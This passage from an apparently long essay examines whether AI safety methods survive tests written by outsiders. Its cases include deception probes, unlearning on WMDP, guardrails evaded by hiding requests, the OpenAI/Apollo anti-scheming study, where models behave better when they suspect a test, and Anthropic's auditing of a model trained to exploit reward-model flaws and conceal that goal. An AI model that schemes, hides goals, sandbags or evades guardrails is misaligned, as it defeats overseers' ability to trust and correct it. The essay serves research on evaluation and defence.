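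However, Intharah and colleagues found that new methods beat SMOTE less often on data their authors had modified or generated (75.3% of decided comparisons) than on original data (80.1%). The analysis was exploratory and both figures come from authors' tests of their own methods, so it can't rule out a bias in favor of those methods. But it does suggest that authors who made their own data gained no extra advantage over authors who merely chose it. SFMEB and MBCdeg are less reassuring examples, since their authors mainly used simulated data and both methods did worse on the other team's simulations.

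The size of the effect matters more than either of these points. In an old field such as SMOTE research, the differences between methods are now tiny, so a small bias can decide which one ranks first. The first attempt at a new problem may make a much larger difference. The handover checker, for instance, cut the omission rate by 27 points. Picking the best of 100 independent designs would inflate that figure by only about 5 points if the standard deviation were 2. Selection couldn't plausibly account for the whole drop, so the claim that the problem is tractable still holds.

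The claim that the checker beats the one-line instruction is weaker. The checker led by 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.2. If the team had tried ten independent sets of jobs and reported only the one with the checker's largest lead, the expected lead would be about 3.4 points even if the two methods were equally good. That is roughly half the reported lead, and it doesn't include any advantage from the extra time the team spent on the checker.

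A new problem may also have no rival methods, which removes some of the temptation because a team can't claim to beat methods that don't exist. The team will still want a comparison, usually with an undefended model or a reference baseline that it sets up itself. How far its method leads then depends partly on how hard the team tried to make the baseline work. In the SMOTE studies, a careless team was at least comparing its method with a technique that thousands of people knew how to run, whereas with a new threat, nobody else knows what a well-made baseline would score.

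The home advantage of such a method is unknown, because the formula requires both a rival method and an outside test. The record in other fields suggests assuming some advantage, at least when a method is claimed to be better than others, until other researchers have tested it on their own cases.

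## What later tests showed about safety methods introduced with their own tests

A few safety methods have now gone through tests that other people wrote. They are too few to give a win rate like the ones from bioinformatics, and they weren't chosen at random. But the results show whether particular claims held up, and sometimes how much of a published score depended on the original team's choices.

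### Detectors of machine-written text

Developers of many detectors of machine-written text claim at least 99% accuracy. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) complained in *RAID* that these developers typically generate their own test data instead of using shared tests, so readers had no good way to verify the claims. Dugan's team built a shared test with more than six million texts from 11 language models. It covers eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry, and several ways of generating and altering the text. They then ran 12 off-the-shelf detectors on it.

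A detector that flags everything catches all machine-written text, so a detector's accuracy on such text means little unless readers also know how often it flags human writing. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts by mistake, but they couldn't get ZeroGPT below 16.9%. The table gives the share of unaltered machine-written text that five of the other detectors caught.

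| Detector | All 11 models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 99.1% (GPT-2) | 58.1% (MPT) |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 99.6% (ChatGPT) | 45.2% (MPT) |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 99.4% (ChatGPT) | 24.8% (MPT) |
| RoBERTa-Large (GPT-2) | 56.7% | 96.3% (GPT-2) | 33.8% (GPT-4) |
| LLMDet | 35.0% | 55.1% (Llama 2) | 18.9% (ChatGPT) |

Four of the 12 detectors caught at least 99% of the text from at least one language model. A team that tested only on that model's text could have truthfully reported a 99% detection rate. Detection also depended on how the model generated the text. Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote under one setting, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote under another.

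These figures date from May 2024 and cover the language models of that time. Dugan and colleagues don't print each detector's original score beside their own, so the results are more useful as evidence against the 99% claims in general than as a measure of how far any one detector's score fell. For later entrants, they withheld the labels for 10% of the data and split the public leaderboard into detectors trained on RAID and all others. A high score on the first list shows only that a detector can learn to recognize text from these 11 models.

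### Probes for deception

As a language model processes text, it produces lists of internal numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these as input. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on factual statements that followed an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They tested the probes on scenarios that included role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In their main result, a probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of harmless ones.

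Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the headline result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The original paper describes averaging the probe's scores over each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses exceed it, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual word fragments, pooled across all the responses. With the calibration corrected, detection on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop came entirely from how the original team had set the threshold, so it is not evidence of a flaw in the test. A reader of the original paper alone could not have found the problem.

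Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released a harder test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. It includes lies models tell under instruction and lies they learn to tell through training. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of this kind did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained similar probes and tested them on four parts of the benchmark with one model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They report AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on half of the same part and tested on the other half. This probe uses activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

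| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.94 |

A score of 0.14 is far worse than guessing. The probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie 86% of the time, so the activations evidently differ between the two, but in the opposite direction from what the probe had learned. What a probe learns from one kind of lie may not apply to another.

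The original team's own test sets show the same thing. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for a small Llama model on the role-play data and tested it on three of the other sets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging, while probes trained directly on each set scored at least 0.869. More varied training data may help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) attributes the failures to narrow training data and reports average scores of about 0.98 on unseen writing styles after adding more styles to the training set.

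Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something and lie about it. One model uses feminine endings for the user when it translates her English sentence into French, then denies knowing her gender when she asks. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The 2025 probe scored a median of 0.85 on lies that models told under instruction, in a test its inventors hadn't written. It scored 0.52 on the models trained to lie, where guessing gives 0.50. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them.

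*Did you lie?* itself introduces a new probe together with new tests. The probe reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. It scored 0.65 on the trained liars, the best of the methods that don't read the model's written reasoning. On the instructed lies, also one of the paper's own tests, it scored 0.81, slightly below the older probe.

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried to do better on the same models by training larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. They tested the probes on seven of the institute's deceptive models and one they had trained themselves. The probes scored above 0.90 on four of the institute's models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at mathematics. They scored 0.997 on the group's own model.

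Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a simple baseline, which compares how likely the model is to admit the lie with how likely it is to deny it. Its median score across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Detection on these models has improved a lot since June, but the probe doesn't appear to be the reason.

Reporting only AUROC can also make a probe look nearly finished when it still misses many cases at low false-positive rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases when allowed to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when allowed to flag 1%.

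### Hazardous knowledge and unlearning

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) paired a test with a method for *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The current version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), 1,273 of them cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. The 2024 paper claimed that the method lowered a model's score on the benchmark while keeping its general abilities.

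The March 2024 version of the paper calls the method CUT, while later papers often use the name RMU. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) treats these as two names for one method. Anyone comparing an early CUT result with a later RMU result should check that only the name changed, because a retest of one version may not confirm or refute a claim about the other.

The WMDP paper does more to check its result than many joint papers do. It used 122 biosecurity questions, removed from the public set because they were too sensitive, as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the method's effect wasn't confined to the published questions. But the same team assembled both sets, and a lower score on either could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer produces it when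 asked in this way.

Across AI safety, defences have often done much worse once other researchers designed tests specifically to defeat them. For unlearning benchmarks, much of the later criticism concerns the difference between removing a model's knowledge and blocking access to it. A benchmark that only counts right answers can't distinguish the two. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) retested unlearned models on WMDP. It excluded one method, which had outperformed the others, because that method filters prompts and leaves the model's knowledge in place.

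WMDP's official answers may also be unreliable. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusal training to check the questions. It flagged 20% as having a wrong official answer, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. The model could also be wrong, but people who spot-checked the questions found a similarly high error rate.

Errors in WMDP's answer key have passed from the joint paper into another team's benchmark, Liars' Bench, which reuses WMDP questions. They matter more there than in unlearning studies, which compare a model's average score before and after unlearning. Random errors in the key mostly make a real drop in that average look smaller. Liars' Bench labels an answer a lie when the model gets a question right under harmless phrasings and wrong under a harmful one. The checking model disagreed with the official answer in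 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Cooney and colleagues don't know how much this changes the results for lie detectors.

WMDP is still in use. *ICCU* tests a new unlearning method on it, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to test existing methods.

### Whose refusals count

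Even when a method is retested on new cases, it can still get credit for something it didn't do. Many papers test a *guardrail*, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the model, and report how often the whole system refuses. That rate includes harmful requests the model would have refused on its own. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's own in *0%, 45%, or 99%*.

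When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the target model. Zhang and colleagues counted exact matches to that message as guardrail refusals, then had another model judge which of the remaining responses were refusals by the target model. They applied this method to one text guardrail and two target models, using the same 100 harmful requests while varying what the guardrail could read.

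| What the guardrail read | Guardrail's refusals | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request, which was in a part of the input it can't read | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the first two situations in a real system, but the third can exist only in an evaluation, because whoever runs a guardrail cannot read the request that an attacker has hidden. It still appears in published work because a widely copied piece of evaluation code stores only one version of each prompt, so every part of the defence receives whatever the benchmark recorded. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in four other released test programs. When they rescored another defence using only what an attacker would send, its largest measured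 benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 and was no longer statistically significant.

The guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. On one target model, a guardrail blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text, but only 3% of them had succeeded without it. Another model was much more compliant, and a guardrail that could read the relevant input cut the success rate from 60% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues say they measured whether the guardrail or the model produced the refusals, not whether the systems were safe. To show safety, a paper also has to report how the model does without a guardrail.

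A team that builds its own benchmark often writes the test program too, so it could easily give its guardrail the wrong version of the prompt without noticing. That mistake would make the result wrong even if the test cases were excellent.

### Four outcomes

When a paper introduces both a benchmark and a method, either can last without the other. Here, a benchmark lasts if other teams keep using it and it still measures something they need, and a method lasts if it works on tests its makers didn't write.

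Continued use of a test doesn't show that it is still a good one. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that computer security researchers kept using some early intrusion-detection datasets for over a decade, although these had become obsolete within two years.

| Outcome | Closest case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both last | MACHIAVELLI | Others reuse the games, and the artificial conscience still compares well |
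| Only the benchmark lasts | The 2025 deception probe | Others reuse the test sets, but the probe fails on trained liars |
| Only the benchmark lasts, provisionally | WMDP | The questions are in regular use, but a low score may not mean the knowledge is gone |
| Only the method lasts | Binoculars | It was the best of the open-source detectors on RAID |
| Neither lasts | RoBERTa-Large (GPT-2) | It misses most GPT-4 text, and a test on GPT-2 text couldn't reveal this |

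Several of these placements are debatable. The 2025 probe still detects instructed lies across many models, so its inventors were right that probes can pick up something about lying, but the hope that one probe would work for every kind of lie failed. Binoculars fits its row loosely because the makers of text detectors seldom offered their test data as a shared benchmark that a method could outlast. The tests in *Did you lie?* are only a few months old, so it is too soon to place them. Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't belong in the table because it didn't compare the guardrails' results with their makers' original claims.

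A method can fail without discrediting the benchmark introduced with it. WMDP's questions could still show that an ordinary model has hazardous knowledge even if RMU turned out to remove none of it. A failed method can even make a benchmark more useful by giving later teams a known weak result to compare with.

The exception is a method that scores well on its own benchmark but fails an outside test of the same thing, because the benchmark should have caught the failure. Readers have to judge whether the outside test did measure the same thing. The role-play data wasn't built from models trained to lie and provided little information about them, so the probe's failure on those models shows that the data is narrow. A low WMDP score for a model that kept all its hazardous knowledge would be a more serious fault, because researchers use those scores to judge whether unlearning has worked.

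### What the record leaves open

These cases probably make joint papers look worse than they are. A retest that overturns a claim is more interesting, and therefore easier to publish, than one that confirms it. Suppose 10 of 20 retested methods hold up. If researchers publish 80% of the failures and 30% of the successes, readers see eight failures and three successes, and conclude that nearly three-quarters of the methods failed.

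A retest can show that a detector missed a lie only if we know the model was lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that current tests seldom establish this. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions, and a model trained to give false answers may do so automatically. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere. Chughtai co-wrote the 2025 probe paper, so this criticism partly concerns his own tests. It also helps the case for the probe, because some of the probe's apparent failures may be cases where the model was not lying.

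Cooney and colleagues found evidence for this. A model from Liars' Bench that was supposed to believe its user was male acted on that belief in only 49% of new situations where it was relevant. Cooney and colleagues' own models did better, at 60% and 78%, but the team had kept only the runs in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. This selection favoured another detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, which scored 0.82. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that their probe did badly on the model that fails at mathematics because the model doesn't always believe it has a hidden goal. They support this with further tests, in which the probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. However, they had an interest in finding such an explanation because the probe was their own method.

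A method first tested on an existing benchmark can also do worse in later tests. Zhang and colleagues used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests written by other researchers, to measure the 63-point benefit that shrank to 3. The defence's makers couldn't have shaped those requests, but the choice of what the defence could read was enough to produce the result. If methods first tested on existing benchmarks lose just as much in later tests, then papers that introduce a method and a benchmark together have no special problem.

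Nobody seems to have checked this. A fair check would start with a list of safety methods, half from joint papers and half from papers that used existing benchmarks, matched by year and type of problem. A neutral team would write new test cases for each problem, run every method on the list along with a simple baseline, and publish all the results. For each method it would calculate the drop in its lead over the baseline, just as for home advantage, and then compare the averages:

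extra loss in joint papers = average loss (joint) − average loss (borrowed)

If joint papers' leads fell from 20 points to 8 on average, and other papers' leads fell from 12 to 6, the joint papers' leads would have shrunk by 6 points more. If losses varied between methods with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would need about 63 methods in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

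Matching would be difficult, because a problem new enough to need its own benchmark may not have any methods tested on a borrowed one. It would be easier to use papers that tested the same method on both kinds of benchmark, as Chen and colleagues did in *ShieldAgent*. The authors and the method would then be the same in each comparison, so neither could explain why methods had consistently larger leads on their authors' own benchmarks, if they did. The benchmarks might still measure different things, so this check would also need new cases written to each benchmark's original specification.

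## Safeguards that make joint work credible

A team that has to write its own test will always have an interest in the result, but it can limit how much that interest affects the numbers. Safeguards address different weaknesses and take anywhere from a few minutes of record-keeping to months of another organisation's time, so it matters which ones a given claim needs.

### Freezing the test before tuning the method

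A *frozen test* is one whose cases, labels and scoring rule the team fixed and recorded before it tuned the method. The record can be a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if even one character of the file changes. A team can publish the hash in March, keep the cases private until September, and then prove that it altered nothing in between. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test-makers do this routinely and later reveal a random part of the cases so that others can check them.

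Freezing stops a team from trying ten test designs and reporting the one that suits its method. In the earlier calculation, that selection alone gave one of two equally good methods a lead of about 3 points. With *registration*, the team also records what it expects to find, how it will analyse the results and what would count as success.

A single student can put these safeguards in place. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) examined whether planted documents can make an AI system give wrong answers about UK building regulations, and whether three layers of defence can prevent it. The student registered ten hypotheses, with tests and thresholds, and froze a benchmark of 150 questions before the first attack, so nobody could rewrite the predictions to fit the results. The student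 had predicted that the system's graph of extracted facts would be an easier target than its text, but attacks on the graph succeeded on 22 questions and attacks on the text on 33.

A defence can meet a registered threshold without doing what the threshold was meant to test. The full defence in the thesis met its registered criterion for reducing successful attacks, but every version with a fact-checking layer did so by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions. That layer also lowered accuracy by up to 74 points when no false documents had been planted. The threshold couldn't distinguish a system that detects false documents from one that declines to answer. The thesis concludes that a low attack success rate means little unless the refusal rate is reported with it.

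Freezing the benchmark also preserves any bias it started with. A team that already plans to build a checker that reads logs may write 400 handover jobs full of mistakes that are easy to see in a log, and then freeze them.

Strictly freezing a test can also lock in errors, because teams often discover them only when they see the scores. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) built a filter that removes passwords and personal details from a shared screen before an AI assistant reads it. They committed to a written protocol before producing any results, then found a fault in the program that generated one family of test cases. The fault had made the secrets easy to find and given the filter a perfect score. On the corrected cases, the filter caught fewer than 9%. Negi and Beshane regenerated the cases, disclosed the change and declined to call the study preregistered. A sensible freeze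 therefore allows corrections, provided that the team dates and explains them and reports the scores on both versions.

The freeze has to cover software too. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) compared language models that explain security flaws in code. Partway through, the program serving the models replaced two models' files, so those models' earlier answers came from the old files and their later ones from the new files. Ghifiardi and Rachman also couldn't reproduce a figure of 57% that they had already published, because they hadn't kept the individual outputs. They now plan to record the model's fingerprint with every response and exclude any run in which it changes.

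### When the method changes after the freeze

Freezing a test does little good if the team keeps changing the method to fit it. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026), an independent researcher working alone, built a filter that inspects each command an AI agent is about to run and decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it for review. The filter relies mostly on 170 written rules that match patterns in commands. Yang also released two sets of test scenarios.

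The paper raises the problem itself, under the name self-refereeing. When the same authors develop a benchmark and a system together, Yang writes, the benchmark "implicitly encodes the system's strengths". Yang responds by keeping some suspicious rules out of the product, writing a second and broader set of scenarios, and publishing everything so that others can disagree with the labels. The paper reports these results:

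| Scenarios | Rules in use | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 internal | Ordinary rules only | 95.0% |
| 300 internal | Ordinary rules and four that match the benchmark's made-up web domains | 97.0% |
| 630 further | Rules patched after misses on these scenarios | 96.7% |

The four extra rules match addresses such as evil.com, which the internal scenarios use to stand for an attacker. They change the verdict on about six of the 300 scenarios. Yang rightly leaves them out of the product and headlines the lower figure, but this removes only a small and obvious part of the problem, because Yang developed the ordinary rules on the same 300 scenarios. An early version with 22 rules gets 44.3% of the scenarios right, and the next version, with 68 rules, gets 94.0%. The 95.0% mostly shows how well the rules fit the scenarios used to develop them.

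The 630 further scenarios began as something better, because Yang wrote them after freezing a version of the rules. But whenever a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The paper states plainly that the resulting 96.7% is not a score on unseen cases. (A separate comparison in the paper gives 95.4% for the same scenarios.)

A rule written in response to a missed scenario will nearly always get that scenario right, so the filter could have scored 94% or 70% before patching and still reached 96.7% afterwards. Someone who installs the filter will face commands that Yang has never seen. Unless the patches generalise well, its accuracy on those commands will be closer to the score before patching, which the paper doesn't report. Readers can't infer that score from the number of patches either, because the paper gives 170 as the number of rules in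 both the frozen version and the later one. Recording the score before adding the first patch would have taken almost no effort.

Yang's abstract makes clear to a careful reader that 96.7% does not measure performance on new cases, and many papers are less candid. But the disclosure doesn't give readers a score for new cases. The open release helps more, because anyone who can obtain the frozen rules could run them on the 630 scenarios and get that score in an afternoon. Even that score would depend on a single author, since Yang wrote both the rules and the scenarios described as "independent" of them.

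### Giving the test and the method to different people

Researchers can less easily shape a test around their method when other people write the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, divided the work this way in a 2025 study of *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. They measured scheming indirectly by counting *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. Their method was to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written policy against deception before acting.

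According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI led most of the model training, while Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis. The separation was incomplete, because Apollo also built training environments and the two teams shared the training and test datasets. The main safeguard for the result was that different researchers had built the test environments independently, by different methods and for different uses. The test set had more than 180 environments across 26 evaluations, and the models had trained on none of them.

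The table combines covert action rates with Apollo Research's figures on how often the models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After | Reasoning about being tested before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold. Choosing a favourable test design might produce a lead of a few points, but it could hardly produce a drop this large in environments that other people had built.

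The last two columns make the results harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason alone. The researchers showed this by editing a model's reasoning. It took covert actions more often when they removed suspicion of a test, and less often when they added it. Training against scheming may therefore have made the models more honest, better at noticing tests, or both. Explicit reasoning about being tested also rose in a separate OpenAI training run aimed purely at capabilities, from 2.0% to 20.6% of samples.

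By a rough calculation, this explicit suspicion could explain only part of the drop in covert actions. For o3, the share of samples that mention a test rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if every additional suspicious sample would otherwise have contained a covert action, suspicion would account for less than a fifth of the drop. For o4-mini, it would account for at most 4.6 of the 8.4 points, a little over half. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and these figures would not count such cases.

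A model may recognise a test no matter who wrote it, so giving the evaluation to another organisation can't solve that problem. Two teams can also share the same mistaken idea of what scheming looks like. An outside evaluator may depend on the developer for access, as Apollo did when it needed OpenAI's permission to read the models' hidden reasoning. The partner also has to work for months on someone else's method.

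### Keeping people blind

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic separated the roles by controlling what people knew. They wanted to find out which techniques work for *alignment auditing*, the search for hidden goals in a trained model. To test this, they needed a model with a hidden goal that someone could confirm.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how one team built a model with a hidden objective behind a strict information barrier. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team trained Claude to exploit 47 of the flaws and held back the other five as a check. Claude also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it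 had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits. The team also trained it never to admit to this goal.

Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how it came to behave this way. After a period of open-ended work, Anthropic gave them one example of the odd behaviour and asked them to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams correctly traced it to the flaws in reward models and identified all 52 of them. They did this by finding the few training documents that described the flaws. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed.

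The auditors couldn't tune their techniques to the hidden goal, because they didn't know what it was. The grading was also more reliable than in most tests for deception, because the graders had planted the goal themselves.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, and notes that a real hidden goal may not leave a convenient set of documents to find. The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, and when every model in a game is defective, an auditor who always reports a problem is always right. Anthropic later ran a blind game that mixed three models trained to sabotage the company with two harmless ones, so false alarms could count against the auditor.

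Blinding is hard to maintain because people who have played a game once know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names this as a limit of games with human auditors. Later work gives up some secrecy to allow reuse. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the first game's model so that others could try techniques on it, though its hidden behaviour is now public. *AuditBench* (2026) builds on that start with a shared benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measures how much each tool helps an automated auditor.

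A team without a partner can try to separate the roles among its own members. Ghifiardi and Rachman plan to do this with storage permissions. The person or program that proposes a change sees only the development cases, someone else runs the jobs, and an independent evaluator controls the held-out cases and the freeze. The person who approves a release cannot be the only reviewer of their own research. Ghifiardi and Rachman haven't yet run the procedure, so nobody knows how well it keeps the roles separate in a small group whose members talk informally.

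### Holding out whole families of cases

When a team splits its cases at random, the held-out half resembles the half it used for development. If most planted mistakes in the handover jobs are arithmetic slips, a random split puts arithmetic slips in both halves. Holding out a whole family of mistakes, such as errors of judgement, tests whether the method works on kinds of mistake that the team didn't use to develop it.

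Negi and Beshane did this with a filter that removes secrets and personal details from screens. They wrote new filtering rules while looking at five types of screen, then froze the filter and the scoring program. They scored the filter once, on new examples of those five types and on three types they had held out. They also ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, and gitleaks, a scanner for leaked credentials, on the same screens. The table shows the share of secrets and personal details that each tool removed. The middle-column figures for Presidio and gitleaks were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

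| Tool | Five familiar screen types | Three held-out types |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptFence | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| Presidio | 67.5% | 45.9% |
| gitleaks | 24.8% | 9.0% |

PerceptFence did better on the held-out screen types than on the five familiar ones, so its rules weren't merely fitted to those five. But the rival tools did worse on the held-out types, and PerceptFence's lead over Presidio grew from 20 points to more than 51. This may mean that the held-out screens happened to contain more of what PerceptFence is good at catching. The same people chose the held-out types and wrote the screens, so a reader can't rule that out. The held-out result also rests on 423 secrets but only three types of screen, so luck in the choice of types matters far more than luck in the choice of secrets.

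Producing more cases doesn't help with this. In another part of the study, Negi and Beshane had a program generate 9,600 cases and scored them with a separately written checking program. They say this did not break "author-level or methodological circularity", because they had written the templates, the labels, the filter and the checker themselves. A program can only produce variations on what its authors already thought might go wrong. Using an AI system to write the cases doesn't necessarily bring in a second author either. For the screen test, Negi and Beshane report that one AI agent drafted both the new filtering rules and the program that generated the screens.

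The generated cases were still useful. PerceptFence reached the intended outcome on all 11 of its authors' handwritten examples but removed only 39.8% of the secrets in the generated set. The authors had deliberately included families for which the filter had no rule, and Presidio did better on these, by 23.8% to 15.4%. Other teams can include such cases too, since they usually know roughly where their method is weak.

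Negi and Beshane also avoided changing the filter after seeing its final test results, the step that spoiled AgentTrust's second test. After the final run on the screens, they could see why the filter had missed some private keys, and a small change to one rule would probably have caught those keys. They reported the misses without changing the rule.

Holding out families leaves less material for development, which is a problem when a team has only four or five. Testing on the held-out families can also reveal side effects. On the held-out screens, PerceptFence kept only 76.3% of the words a user would need and removed one server address every time it appeared.

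### Tuning simple baselines as hard as the new method

To avoid neglecting the baseline, the team can give it a budget similar to the new method's, in hours or number of attempts, and report both budgets. Better still, the team can assign the baseline to someone who wants it to win.

Anthropic's auditing game shows how much this can change the interpretation of a result. The most successful team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time to find the revealing documents. The team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that picks out concepts active inside a model, and gave the model a phrase about AI systems with worrying behaviour. This seemed to show that the tool had extracted knowledge the model was concealing. Anthropic then used the same phrase to search the training documents by meaning, without the tool, and this worked equally well.

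The autoencoder was still better at a harder task. When the researchers started from an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, the baseline search returned other recipes, while the autoencoder found concepts related to flaws in reward models. Comparing the two was more informative than an outright win for the autoencoder would have been, because it showed where the autoencoder was useful and where it wasn't.

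AgentTrust's comparison with other systems is less convincing. The strongest of them was DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that judged each command from a short prompt with no examples. It gave the right verdict on 82.3% of the 300 internal scenarios, against 95.0% for rules that Yang had developed on those same scenarios. A better comparison would have included the written labelling guide in DeepSeek-V3's prompt and used the 204 scenarios that the benchmark sets aside for development to prepare the model. Even without this, DeepSeek-V3 let through fewer of the commands that Yang had labelled for blocking (2.3%, compared with 5.4% for AgentTrust), though it also stopped or flagged more harmless ones.

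The way a team selects cases can undo all its work on a baseline. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model. In the handover example, suppose the instruction and the checker each catch half of the difficult mistakes, independently of each other. If the team discards the jobs on which the instruction succeeded because they seem too easy, the instruction scores 0% and the checker 50%. The team should choose its cases without looking at the baseline's results, or filter on the failures of both methods.

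Carefully tuning a baseline takes only days for most simple techniques. The main drawback is that the new method may then lose to it. Tuning also can't help when the team overlooks a baseline entirely, as happened with the SMOTE studies that left out plain class weighting.

### Running the nearest outside test

Even when no existing test measures the new threat, there is usually one for a related threat. By comparing its method with a rival on both that test and its own benchmark, a team can estimate how much its method gains from being tested on a benchmark the team built.

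The anti-scheming study includes a check of this kind. OpenAI measured deception in a set of conversations that represent real use of ChatGPT, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Training against scheming reduced deception on this set from 31.4% to 14.2%, a drop of a little over half, compared with a thirtyfold drop in the scheming environments. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the training benefits from being tested in environments built alongside it. OpenAI also says it doesn't fully understand why the gain was smaller, and suspects that models recognising tests may play a part.

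The smaller figure is arguably more useful for deciding how much to trust the training in practice, because it comes from conversations that are closer to what users do and give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Running an existing test usually takes little more than computing time. The test may miss the new threat altogether, in which case a poor score on it isn't evidence against the method. It can still reveal other damage, as TruthfulQA did in the work on emergent misalignment.

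### Inviting people to break the method

A fixed test covers only the failures its authors foresaw, but an adaptive test can expose others. Negi and Beshane cite two examples from computer security. Carlini and Wagner got past ten proposed methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen defences, all of which had looked good in their authors' own evaluations. Negi and Beshane did not run an adaptive test on PerceptFence, and they expect that one would lower its scores.

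The safeguard matters most when somebody will try to defeat the method once it is in use, as with filters and guardrails. It seems less important for the handover problem, where no attacker is hiding mistakes. A colleague who knows how the checker works could still look for mistakes it can't detect, such as those that never appear in the log.

OpenAI backed a public contest that offered $500,000 in prizes and included scheming among its topics. A small team can instead give a colleague the method, a week to try to break it, and a reason to succeed. A failure to break the method is weak evidence if little effort went into the attempt, as when an author attacks their own method for only an afternoon. The paper should therefore report who tried, for how long, and with what access.

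### Handing a hidden set to a third party

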